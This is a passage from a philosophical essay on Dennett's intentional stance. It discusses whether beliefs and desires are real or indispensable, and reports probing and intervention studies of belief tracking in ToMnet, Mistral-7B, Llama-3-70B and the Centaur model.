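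McGregor and Chrisley also accuse Dennett of arguing in a circle, because he explains the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and desires and then defines a believer as something the stance predicts. They describe the blob in physical terms so they can ask which features of a system make the stance useful. The question also comes up in AI safety. A reader's comment on *grokking the intentional stance* points out that people expect a goal-directed AI to behave in new ways once it is out in the world. If "goal-directed" only means that the intentional stance predicts the AI's behaviour, we still need to know why the stance predicts it.

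The three conditions may be too easy to meet to answer this question. Suppose that a cart stands at the foot of the slope, where the rocks always land. Rocks then tend to end up in the cart, and the easiest way to predict where one will be halfway down is from its start and its end. If you move the cart while a rock is rolling, the rock follows the same path but misses the cart. All three conditions hold, so we should expect the rock to behave as if it wanted to land in the cart and believed that the cart was still there. It does behave that way, but it is simpler to say that it rolls to the bottom.

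The blob is harder to redescribe this way because it goes to different places in different trials, and those places are alike in that the ball is on course to fall there. Bennett requires beliefs and desires to unite episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. His requirement would therefore rule out attributing them to the rock. It would give some support for attributing them to the blob, and more if the blob could also climb over obstacles or follow the ball across a different floor.

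McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for any deterministic policy, one can invent an environment and a goal for which that policy is the only best one. A deterministic policy is a complete rule for what a system does in every situation, with nothing left to chance. In the simplest case, we say the system believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They doubt that such a description would often be useful, and admit that their framework offers no way to tell which descriptions are better. Since a description in terms of beliefs and goals is always available, the 2020 argument depends heavily on its second condition, that the description be practical.

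### What remains when the mechanism is visible

Which way of predicting is practical depends on who is making the prediction. The ultra-scientist needs to mention where the ball ends up partly because the slope is so rugged. The release settings that send the blob left form a long list of numbers with no obvious pattern, so it is much shorter to say that the blob goes where the ball falls. McGregor and Chrisley grant that if the ball always fell on the side where the machine released it, she could describe the blob's behaviour in terms of the release and would not need a goal. She also doesn't know how the blob works, and they accept that if she knew more about its mechanism, she could perhaps reach the same prediction by reasoning forwards.

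So the argument gives a Laplacean predictor no reason to use goals or beliefs. Its calculations take no time or effort, so no method is more practical for it than any other. A neural predictor with a complete model of the blob's insides might not need them either. It could trace the light that reached the blob before the box closed, work out the effects on the blob's neurons (if it has any) and predict that the blob will move towards chute 1. It might even predict the trials in which the blob misses the ball for no apparent reason, which the ultra-scientist can't do.

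The other two conditions concern the blob and its surroundings, and they hold no matter who is watching. The blob tends to get under the ball, and it goes to the wrong place when something diverts the ball out of its sight. McGregor and Chrisley also point out that the blob must be rather clever. If nothing about the ball reaches it after the box closes, it must already have turned what it saw of the release into information about where the ball would come out. A neural predictor that examined the blob should therefore find some difference inside it that correlates with the ball's expected chute. That difference might be an expectation about the ball, or just a command to move left or right.

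Researchers have found separate signals of roughly this kind in the fruit fly. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded neural activity in flies walking on an air-cushioned ball. A bright bar served as a distant landmark, like the sun, and the flies often walked for a long time at a constant angle to it. Activity in one group of neurons, the EPG cells, followed the direction the fly was facing, while activity in another group, the FC2 cells, matched the direction it was trying to go.

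To tell the two apart, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90°, as if the fly had turned. The EPG signal shifted by about 90°, while the FC2 signal on average stayed where it was, and the fly turned to correct for the apparent rotation. A third kind of neuron compares the two signals to steer the fly. The researchers then used light to activate FC2 cells at one of two places in the brain, which they expected to set goals about 180° apart. The flies' chosen directions differed by 166° on average. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes another study, in which researchers manipulated the heading signal while recording from a neuron involved in steering.

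Seeing a mechanism therefore need not make goals disappear. A description of the fly's circuit that left out the two directions it compares would miss how the fly steers. But the blob, or a person, may not have a similar arrangement. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* presents the comparison of two separate signals as one way an insect could work out how far to turn. A critic could also describe the fly's circuit as subtracting one angle from another, without mentioning what the fly wants.

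To identify the goal signal, the researchers selected trials in which the fly returned to its earlier direction after the bar moved, and assumed that its goal had stayed the same throughout. So they inferred the goal from the fly's behaviour even though they could watch its neurons. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more generally that attempts to find goals inside a system depend on what its internal states mean. A neural predictor could forecast the fly's turns without establishing what those states mean, but explaining the turns as corrections would require identifying what the fly was correcting towards.

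Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that one can still attribute beliefs to a system when one knows all its internal states. Let *x* be the state of a device and *y* the state of its environment, and let *G* be the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that an observer counts as good. The device is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* of pairs such that, once the device and its environment are in *R*, they never leave it. We can then interpret a device in state *x* as believing that its environment is in one of the states

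*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*}.

The theorem shows that these beliefs change consistently as new information reaches the device. For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and turns the heater off at 23 and on at 21. While the heater is on, the temperature is between 19 and 23, so we can say the thermostat believes the temperature is in that range. When the heater goes off, the believed range changes to between 21 and 25.

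But the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single "belief" that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose internal states change in complicated ways as she eliminates suspects. They also stress that the observer chooses *G*. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise argues that whether a system is pursuing a goal depends on what one decides to count as meaningful pursuit. So a predictor that sees every neuron can interpret the system in terms of beliefs, but doesn't have to. How informative that interpretation is depends on how closely the system's states are related to what is happening around it.

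### How far a goal is from a desire

McGregor and Chrisley claim to derive only states that resemble beliefs and goals, and they decline to say whether the blob really has either. The ultra-scientist identifies a goal by what usually happens, but people often want things that almost never happen. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week wants to win, but he usually loses his money. She would also have trouble separating a goal from its side effects. Whenever the blob gets under the ball, the ball hits it and it shields the floor, and she can't tell which of these is its goal unless she changes the set-up so that one happens without the others.

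Beliefs raise a similar problem. Two people may hear the same weather forecast and look at the same sky, yet only one of them thinks it will rain. A principle that assigns each person a belief in the most typical state of affairs compatible with their evidence can't account for the difference. Beliefs also depend on how a fact is described. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that it holds a number of biscuits whose square is 49, although the two descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances. They suspect that their framework would have to be extended considerably to capture this distinction, which they think matters for explaining people's delays and errors. A neural predictor might have an advantage, since the two thoughts should differ somewhere in the brain.

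The ultra-scientist also has no idea why anyone would want to be under a falling ball. According to *Pro-social cognition*, when you see someone reach under a table for a pen, the movement makes sense to you as an attempt to get the pen, and you don't just think of the pen as the place where the hand will stop. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, argue that we understand other people's actions through reasoning much like the reasoning we use to decide what to do ourselves. If that is right, part of understanding a desire is seeing the reasons for acting on it. The ultra-scientist could predict the blob and your colleague on his train without seeing those reasons, but she would not know what your colleague would miss if he stayed at home.

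## The case that thinkers and speakers cannot do without them

The ultra-scientist only watches the blob, but Dennett's Martian makes a bet with an Earthling, which Dennett himself recognized as a flaw in his story. You can't bet with something unless you think it understands the terms and wants to win, so the Martian already treats its opponent as having beliefs and desires. If the Martian sees that pattern in one Earthling, it is hard to explain how it could miss the same pattern in Mrs Gardner. Dennett suggests a repair in which the Earthling learns Martian, a language of X-ray signals, and disguises himself as a Martian. His hosts then take him for one of their own and go on seeing the rest of us as particles.

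A listener in Oxford noticed another gap in the story. The Martian could include its opponent in its calculations, in which case it would predict every X-ray pulse of his answer and have no reason to be surprised. Dennett agreed that it would predict the pulses, but said it would see the answer appear in its results word by word, as if on a Ouija board, and would be baffled that a machine with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence. But a string of pulses is neither true nor false. The Martian can be baffled only if it reads the pulses as a sentence about a car, and it can do that because it speaks the language.

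### What a theorist must think of itself

Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to recognise us as believers but must have the concept of a believer. If they observe, theorise, predict and communicate, they must see themselves as intentional systems, his term for things whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts. He credits the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire with making this point powerfully.

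Dennett (1973) puts the argument in three steps in *Mechanism and Responsibility*. You can't have a view of the world without having beliefs, you can't have beliefs without having intentions, and you can't have intentions without seeing at least yourself as a rational agent. The second step relies on Hampshire's claim that we learn about nature by observation only if we decide to test what we think, even if the test is only looking from another side. For example, if you suspect that a house is part of a film set, you walk round to the back to find out.

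The last step is the least secure, because a dog can intend to dig up a bone without any idea of what an intention is, and a weather model can forecast rain without any view of itself. The step is more plausible for a theorist, who has to allow for being wrong. When her forecast fails, she has to distinguish how things are from how she took them to be, which is what she believed. But a Laplacean predictor never makes a mistake, so it has nothing to test. Dennett says he can't see why we would call something intelligent if it had no use for communicating, predicting or observing. A device that predicted perfectly and did nothing else would be a harder case.

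A Martian that makes bets also has to decide whether to accept them. Following the British physicist Donald MacKay, Dennett argues that no information system can contain a complete and true representation of itself, so none has all the data it would need to predict its own future. Nobody else could tell it everything either, for the same reason that an AI could not announce which wine Mrs Gardner's guest would drink. The Martian therefore can't use physics to predict whether it will accept the bet. It has to consider the stakes and its chances, which means treating itself as having goals and information. Dennett adds that anyone can still make ordinary predictions about their own decisions.

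### Malcolm's man on the ladder

Norman Malcolm thought that beliefs and desires could not survive alongside a complete physical account of what people do. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a neurophysiology that could explain every movement of the body except those that outside forces produce. Its laws would have the form

whenever an organism of structure *S* is in neural state *q*, it makes movement *m*.

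Everyday explanations use a different principle:

whenever an organism has goal *G* and believes that *G* requires behaviour *B*, it does *B*, provided that nothing interferes.

Churchland compares the principles of belief-desire psychology to the gas law, but Malcolm thought experience could not refute the principle that people do what they believe will achieve their goals unless something prevents or deters them. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof. He knows there is a ladder, isn't afraid of heights and has nothing else against climbing, yet he stays on the ground. We would conclude that he doesn't really want his hat back. So, on Malcolm's view, no discovery about the brain could show that the principle is false. At most, a discovery could show that the principle never applies to anyone, because nobody has goals or beliefs.

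Malcolm argued that, given a complete neurophysiology, a man's desire for his hat would not explain why he climbed a ladder to get it. If his neural states were enough to send him up the ladder, he would have climbed it in the same way even if he hadn't wanted the hat. Malcolm compared him to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. The door would have opened anyway, so we can't say that the man opened it.

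The comparison fails because the hidden mechanism would have worked whether or not the man turned the knob, whereas the climber's brain would presumably have been in a different state if he hadn't wanted his hat. Similarly, a match lights because its molecules are moving fast enough, but that doesn't mean it would have lit if it had been cold. Malcolm objected that if the same neural state caused both the intention and the climbing, people might always do the opposite of what they intended, which he thought absurd. Dennett's definition of a believer rules this out, because the interpretation that best predicted such people's behavior would credit them with intending what they actually did.

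Dennett's own answer is that arguing with someone can change the causes of his behaviour. When you present an argument, you set air waves in motion, which move the listener's eardrums and have complicated effects in his brain. If someone had told the climber that the hat on the roof wasn't his, the causes of his movements would have been different, and he might have stayed on the ground. So knowing what caused his behaviour doesn't show that nobody could have talked him out of it.

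Dennett distinguishes inputs that work as information from inputs that bypass a person's reasoning. If you creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but not because he has agreed to your request. Both kinds of input have physical causes and effects, so a complete physical explanation is compatible with the distinction.

Dennett also suggests why physical explanations seem to displace explanations by reasons. Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, quotes his example of a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If you move the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp will drag it back to the edge and inspect the burrow again. Once we know how simple this routine is, we stop crediting the wasp with good sense. Dennett warns against drawing the same conclusion about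 a person whose control system would take twenty volumes of fine print to describe. The person's case is different because those volumes would describe, among other things, how the person responds to reasons. Length alone doesn't answer Malcolm, since a cause that takes twenty volumes to describe can be just as sufficient as a simple one.

In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he too was not entirely convinced by his argument, and hoped that it would provoke someone to show that the two kinds of explanation are compatible.

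### Whether anyone can deny that there are beliefs

Malcolm also argued that nobody could consistently state the theory he was attacking. To state something, you have to utter a sentence intentionally. If nobody has intentions, nobody can state anything, including that nobody has intentions. Nobody could have a reason for saying it either. He proposed a motto for his opponents: "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent." Dennett thought the motto conceded too much, because someone without beliefs could neither follow it nor endorse its "therefore".

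In *Saving Belief* (1987), the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker made a similar charge against eliminative materialism, saying it threatened cognitive suicide. People who assert that there are no beliefs seem to be expressing a belief. They also offer reasons for it, and it is unclear how anyone could accept those reasons without coming to believe something.

Churchland had already answered a version of this charge in 1981 by comparing it to a defence of vitalism, the doctrine that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. Suppose a biologist denies that this spirit exists. A vitalist might reply that if she is right, she has no vital spirit, so she must be dead and her words are meaningless. But this reply assumes that nothing can be alive without a vital spirit, which is what the biologist denies. Churchland's critics similarly assume that an assertion is meaningful only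 if it expresses a belief. Churchland expects a better theory of the mind to explain meaning in some other way.

Churchland is right that the charge of self-refutation doesn't disprove his view. However, biologists can now say what being alive consists of without mentioning a vital spirit, whereas nobody has yet explained the difference between a sincere statement, a lie and a slip of the tongue without mentioning what the speaker believes or intends. Until somebody does, eliminative materialists have to argue for their view in the terms they hope to replace. Those terms are therefore practically indispensable for now, but that doesn't show that beliefs exist. Similarly, nobody can truthfully state that there is no language, yet there was none for most of the Earth's history. Malcolm granted that his paradoxes did not establish that the theory was false.

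Still, if beliefs don't exist, it is puzzling that we can't manage without talking about them. Fodor and Lepore observe that the consensus Dennett sketched in 1987 does not try to explain why. Dennett's idea of real patterns suggests an explanation. If the pattern is real and our own conversations depend on it, we would naturally need a way to describe it.

### Taking part and managing

People who agree that someone has beliefs can still treat that person very differently. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes that we can take towards a person. Suppose a friend promises to meet you but doesn't turn up. If you take the *participant* attitude, you may resent it, ask him to explain, and forgive him once he has. If you take the *objective* attitude, you ask what caused him to miss the meeting and how to prevent it next time, and you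 see him as somebody to manage, treat or train.

According to teaching material from the Open University, taking the objective attitude towards someone rules out some of our usual feelings towards them, and so some ways of dealing with them. Strawson's examples are that you can fight such a person but not quarrel with him, and talk to him but not reason with him. Strawson thought that we sometimes take this attitude even towards ordinary adults, for instance to escape the strain of getting involved, but that we couldn't take it towards everyone all the time. Dennett reports that Strawson compared our commitment to the participant attitude with our commitment to learning from experience, which we did not choose and could not give up.

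However, someone can take the objective attitude without taking the physical stance. A swindler manages his victims by keeping careful track of what they believe and want. Fodor and Lepore mention a chess player who always falls for a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. His opponent can exploit this weakness without assuming that he plans his moves rationally. A teacher would instead reason with him, pointing out the fork and expecting him to see why he should have avoided it. Both the opponent and the teacher treat him as having beliefs.

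Strander quotes Dennett's claim that the intentional stance is "a precondition of any moral stance". If that is right, someone who gave up belief-desire psychology would also have to give up the participant attitude. But someone can keep belief-desire psychology and still only manage people, as a swindler does.

### From oneself to other people

Even if the Martians see themselves as believers, they need not see us that way, just as a doctor who knows what anaemia is need not diagnose every pale stranger. Martians who also recognise one another as believers avoid a difficulty that Malcolm raised. He thought that someone who accepted mechanism for everyone but himself would be adopting a form of solipsism, in which his own mind is the only one.

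The Martians might still be inconsistent. If a Martian counts its neighbour as a believer because of how the neighbour is organised, and it finds the same kind of organisation in Mrs Gardner, it has no good reason not to count her too. But it could admit that she has beliefs and then go back to predicting her from particles, without ever using the fact. It would have a reason to use the concept of belief only if it had a purpose that required it. Dennett accepts this when he says that the intentional stance is unavoidable only relative to one's interests, such as wanting to learn what others know.

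A Laplacean Martian does not need Mrs Gardner to tell it when her guest will arrive, because it has already calculated the answer. A less powerful visitor might use her as you use a thermometer, by noticing which of her noises go with which events. But Mrs Gardner, unlike a thermometer, can lie or guess. To decide when to believe her, the visitor has to consider what she was in a position to find out and whether she wants to mislead it, which means treating her as a believer. A neural predictor might detect her lies from her brain activity, but it would still have to compare what she says with what she takes to be true.

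Beliefs and desires are even harder to replace when it comes to promising. If a Martian promises Mrs Gardner that it won't land in her garden, it is committed to what she understood it to be promising, and she can release it by saying she doesn't mind after all. A Martian could instead calculate that certain vibrations of the air would stop her worrying, and produce them. The effect might be the same, but the Martian would not have promised her anything, just as you don't promise a dog anything by speaking to it soothingly.

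How someone arrives at their answer also matters when you ask for their consent. A patient's "yes" does not permit a surgeon to operate if the patient doesn't understand what she proposes, or if somebody has tampered with his judgement. Dennett's stories about a man called Tom help to show what tampering involves. A neurosurgeon has made Tom believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, somebody at a party asks for the brother's name, and Tom is baffled, thinks back to his childhood and realises that he was an only child. In another, he insists both that he is an only child and that he has a brother in Cleveland.

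Dennett argues that nobody can simply implant a belief, because a belief is something a person endorses based on how it fits with his other beliefs. In the first version of the case, Tom can still correct himself, so he could give or refuse consent in the ordinary way. In the second, he no longer responds to evidence about his brother, and his agreement to anything that depended on having a brother would count for very little. In a third version, the surgeon has implanted a whole network of false memories, and Tom readily says that his brother is called Sam. Dennett says we would then have to ask whether a reasonable person taking normal care could have uncovered the deception.

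A Laplacean Martian could hold a whole conversation with a patient about an operation using only physics, by working out which vibrations of the air would lead his mouth to form the word "yes". The patient might never notice anything odd. But if the Martian only wanted him to produce that word, stimulating a nerve would do just as well as explaining the operation. If it wanted his consent, it would have to distinguish a "yes" that he gave for his own reasons from one produced by bypassing them, and it could not do this without considering what he believes and wants. The same applies to an AI that asks for people's consent before acting.

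## Whether trained predictors come to represent beliefs and desires

Engineers who wanted a machine to predict people would probably train it rather than program it to consider what people believe. Training means showing the machine many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. This process rewards only correct predictions. If the machine still developed internal states that tracked what people believe and want, that would suggest such states are useful to a finite predictor. Researchers can look for these states, so experiments have some bearing on this part of the dispute.

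### Reading a network and changing it

When a neural network processes an input, each of its units takes on a numerical value, its activation. Suppose a network has just read the story of Sally and her marble. To find out whether its activations carry information about what Sally believes, researchers can train a *probe*, a much simpler program that receives only the activations. They give the probe the activations for many such stories together with the right answers, and then test it on stories it has not seen. A common kind of probe computes

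*p* = *σ*(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is one more adjustable number, and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The result *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that Sally believes some statement. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might work out Sally's belief for itself from traces of the story, and its success would then tell us little about the network.

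A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A mechanic can tell from the sound of an engine how fast it is turning, although the sound doesn't drive the wheels. Researchers therefore also change the activations that the probe reads, leave the story as it was, and check whether the network's answers change as they should if Sally had believed something else. This is Woodward's test for whether an outcome depends on a coarse variable. The test is much easier to apply to an artificial network than to a brain, because researchers can set every activation to any value.

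### An observer that had read nothing

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict artificial agents that moved around an 11 by 11 grid looking for coloured objects. The training involved no language. ToMnet used an agent's behaviour in a few mazes to predict what it would do in a new one. One part of the network summarised the agent's past behaviour in a short list of numbers, another summarised its actions so far in the current maze, and a third used both summaries to make predictions.

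In one experiment, each agent got most of its reward from one of four objects, and ToMnet received no label identifying that object. The researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent's past behaviour to two numbers and plotted them for 100 agents. An agent's position on the plot showed which object it preferred, even when the researchers had trained ToMnet only to predict the next step. They knew what the agents wanted because they had written the rewards themselves, but no such list of rewards exists for people.

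With more complicated agents, ToMnet needed a longer summary, and the researchers found it hard to see any structure in it. They then penalised the network for the amount of information it kept about each agent. Some of the numbers in the summary came to indicate the type of agent and others its favourite object. The summary also divided one type into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. When they set the summary to the centre of each group, ToMnet predicted that one group would explore mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The agents had been following the wall on one side or the other. So the structure became easier to see when the network was penalised for keeping information, as Dennett's second reply would lead us to expect.

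To study false beliefs, the researchers used agents that could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them. An agent would see its favourite object but had to visit a star elsewhere before returning to consume it. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. Agents that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back towards the old location, while those that couldn't see it turned back as before. ToMnet's input included the whole grid and every swap, yet it correctly predicted that agents would return to the old location when they couldn't have seen the change. It was trained on 40 agents and tested on 40 others. It did wrongly predict that swaps outside an agent's view would have some effect on the agent's behaviour.

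A sceptic can explain this without mentioning beliefs, since ToMnet might have learned only that changes more than two squares away rarely affect an agent's next step. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) makes a related criticism of a successor, ToMnet-N. It attributes most of that network's success on false-belief tests to patterns in the training data, in which about 10% of the scenarios involved false beliefs. That explanation fits the original network less well, because Rabinowitz and colleagues got much the same results when the training included no swaps. ToMnet also predicted that agents would later correct their course, which a rule about the next step does not cover. However, the researchers did not find and alter a state in ToMnet that stood for an agent's false belief.

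ToMnet's developers trained another version of it to state what the agents believed about where the objects were. They first had to train the agents to report their beliefs, and then give ToMnet those reports as examples. The developers acknowledged that the method depends on access to other agents' beliefs and probably won't scale to the real world.

### What a language model tracks about Noor

Language models are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Since people wrote most of the text, the models are predictors of people in a narrow sense. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B, a small model by today's standards. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The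 researchers followed each version with a statement that the pitcher contains either almond milk or oat milk. They trained one set of probes to read whether the statement was true and another to read whether Noor believed it.

Probes could detect whether the statement was true from many of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They found nothing about Noor's belief in most heads, but from a group in the middle layers a probe could read it with over 80% accuracy. Noor believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. A probe that had picked up only whether the statement was true, or only whether she saw the swap, would do no better than chance. A probe that had both facts separately could get at most three of the four combinations right, because it can only add up evidence. The model had therefore probably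 combined the two facts before the probe read its activations.

The researchers then had the model answer two-choice questions about other stories while they pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that marked a statement as false but believed by the main character. They did the same with a second model, DeepSeek-7B.

| Model | Right when the character's belief was true | Right when it was false | Right on both versions of a story |
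|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, after the push | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, after the push | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing Mistral's activations in a random direction left it at 33% on false beliefs, so the effect came from the specific direction and not from disturbing the activations. This is good evidence that the activations help to produce Mistral's answers. The result for DeepSeek is much weaker. After the push, it got more false beliefs right but more true ones wrong, and was hardly better at distinguishing the two versions of a story. The push seems mostly to have made it more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

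These states are also fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers reworded the prompt. The model's representation of the facts stayed fairly stable, but its representation of a character's belief shifted even with changes that should not have mattered. The overview adds that a model may correctly say what somebody believes and then fail to act accordingly. A person keeping track of what Noor believes would not normally lose track because someone rephrased the question.

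### Following a belief through the layers

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation in more detail in Llama-3-70B, which is ten times the size of Mistral-7B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

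The researchers ran the model on a second story, which put Carla first and changed the drinks so that her cup held tea, and copied activations from that run into the run on the original story. When they copied the activations at the last word of the prompt from a late layer, the model answered "tea" about the original story, so those activations evidently contained the answer itself. But when they copied the activations at that word from somewhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. These activations must have represented something like "the drink mentioned first", which was Carla's tea in the second story but Bob's beer in the original.

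The researchers worked out the model's procedure from many such experiments. The model first labels each character, container and drink by the order in which it appears. It then stores the labels for a character and a container alongside the drink that goes with them. To answer a question, it uses the labels of the character and container mentioned to find the drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the word for the drink.

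Another experiment concerned what the characters can see. When a story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model should answer "coffee" about Bob's belief too. The researchers ran the model on a story that said Bob couldn't observe Carla, and replaced its activations for that sentence, in layers 10 to 23, with those from a story that said he could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink Bob would have seen. So its answers about what Bob believes depend on an internal state that records what he can see.

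Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds but not how often. The team found the same mechanism in two other models and in stories from another research group. It is less clear whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs. The way the model matches Carla with her cup and coffee would work equally well for a question about who owes money to whom. The part that deals with what characters can see comes closer to the ordinary idea of a belief, because it lets two characters in the same story have different information.

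### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that real people had made in psychology experiments, such as which of two slot machines to play or whether to accept a gamble. The data came from 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out every experiment in words and gave Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, some further training on the text.

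The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability each model gave to those people's actual choices. The score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments.

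Centaur also handled some experiments that were not in its training data. It was trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted people's choices well when the same task involved magic carpets. In a game where the player had to predict the choices of either a human or an artificial agent, Centaur was right 64% of the time about the humans and 35% of the time about the artificial agent. Human players had also found the humans easier to predict.

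Some of the specialised models use simplified versions of beliefs and desires. A reinforcement learning model, for example, estimates what each slot machine pays and assumes that the player wants money. Centaur has no such quantities written into it, yet it predicted people better than the models that do. Churchland might see this as progress towards a replacement for beliefs and desires. But Centaur may have learned quantities of the same kind, and we can't find out whether it did by comparing its predictions with people's choices.

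Centaur is also a poor example of a compact scheme. Its extra training added roughly 100 million numbers to the model, which take up 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. On average they save about 0.2 bits per choice compared with Llama alone, so Centaur would have to predict more than eight billion choices before it saved as many bits as the added numbers take up. Storing those numbers more compactly would reduce that figure.

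In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". They object that it proposes no mechanisms. A good theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. But if Centaur were trained on data from imaginary people who did this, it would probably predict their behaviour too. They also point out that the human participants never saw the written versions of the experiments given to Centaur.

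Their criticism seems right about explanation. If a model could fit almost any pattern of behaviour, its success with the actual pattern doesn't explain why people behave that way. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial agent shows that the trained model is specific to people, but that specificity came from the data.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a test based only on outputs may give the same rating to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. It says that Centaur's supporters need to defend their assumption that mental states are functional states. Dennett would defend an even more permissive view. But this debate is about whether Centaur itself is like a mind. A predictor could represent a person's beliefs without working as that person does, just as an astronomer's computer can represent the position of Mars without moving as Mars does.

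Researchers could use probes and interventions to test whether Centaur represents its participants' beliefs. Suppose the better of two slot machines has paid badly so far, so the player reasonably but falsely believes the other one is better. Researchers could train a probe to read which machine the player thinks is better, both when the payouts so far are misleading and when they aren't. They could then reverse the state the probe found and see whether Centaur predicted that the player would switch machines. If it did, and if the same state affected what Centaur predicted the player would say about the machines, it would be fair to call that state a representation of the player's belief.

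### What the models had already read

Language models learn from novels, court reports, advice columns and other writing in which people explain one another by what they believe and want. If a model trained on such text has an internal state that represents what a person believes, it may have learned to track beliefs because people write about them. A Martian could also learn about beliefs by reading our novels, but Nozick's objection concerns a Martian that has not learned about them from us.

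Centaur's results show that it has the same problem. Before it had seen any of the choices in the training data, Llama predicted people almost as well as the psychologists' specialised models did. It must have got most of that ability from text.

Findings from models trained on text still have some value, because to predict the next word of a story about Noor, a model has to anticipate what she will do as well as copy the word "believes". The state that researchers found in Mistral also affected its answers to questions about what characters would do next. But we can't tell how much of this a model could learn from a record of people's movements. ToMnet avoids this problem because it had no access to language. However, its agents were simple programs trained to seek rewards, so it is not surprising that a network trained to predict them learned what they were seeking.

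More relevant evidence would come from a predictor trained only on brain activity and movement. The brain-data models described earlier don't provide it, because they either predict mainly neural activity or rely on language. Such an experiment would also need to test the probe on the raw recordings as a control. A person's brain presumably contains information about what she believes, so the probe might read her beliefs directly from the recordings. According to Zhu and colleagues, neuroscientists have found single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex that encode information about other people's beliefs. If the probe did as well on the raw recordings as on the predictor's activations, the predictor might only be passing on information already in the recordings. Researchers would have to show that the predictor had either made the beliefs easier to read or kept information about them while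 discarding other detail, and that its predictions depended on that information.

### When two models must share a variable

Since nobody has done that experiment, it helps to ask whether there is any general reason to expect different predictors to arrive at the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes but doesn't observe directly. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with completely different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that hers is recoverable from Bob's. Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

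- *mediation*: once you know Λ, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂;
- *redundancy*: you can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

They call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

For example, suppose two newspapers report on a football match that one team must win. Both always name the winner correctly, and their reports are otherwise unrelated. If Alice's latent is which team won, it meets both conditions. Bob has never heard of winning, so he explains the reports with some other latent, perhaps a list of everywhere the ball went. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent to satisfy mediation too, because otherwise it would not fully explain why the reports are related.

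Now suppose that some value of Bob's latent left the winner open, giving the home team a probability *q* of having won. By mediation, the two reports are independent once that value is fixed. The probability that the first paper names the home team and the second names the visitors is therefore

*q* × (1 − *q*).

But the papers never disagree, so this must be zero, and *q* must be either 0 or 1. Bob's latent therefore always determines who won, even though he has no word for it.

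The converse of the theorem also holds. Bob could use either newspaper's report as his latent, so Alice can be sure that her latent is recoverable from his only if it meets the redundancy condition, which requires it to be recoverable from each report separately.

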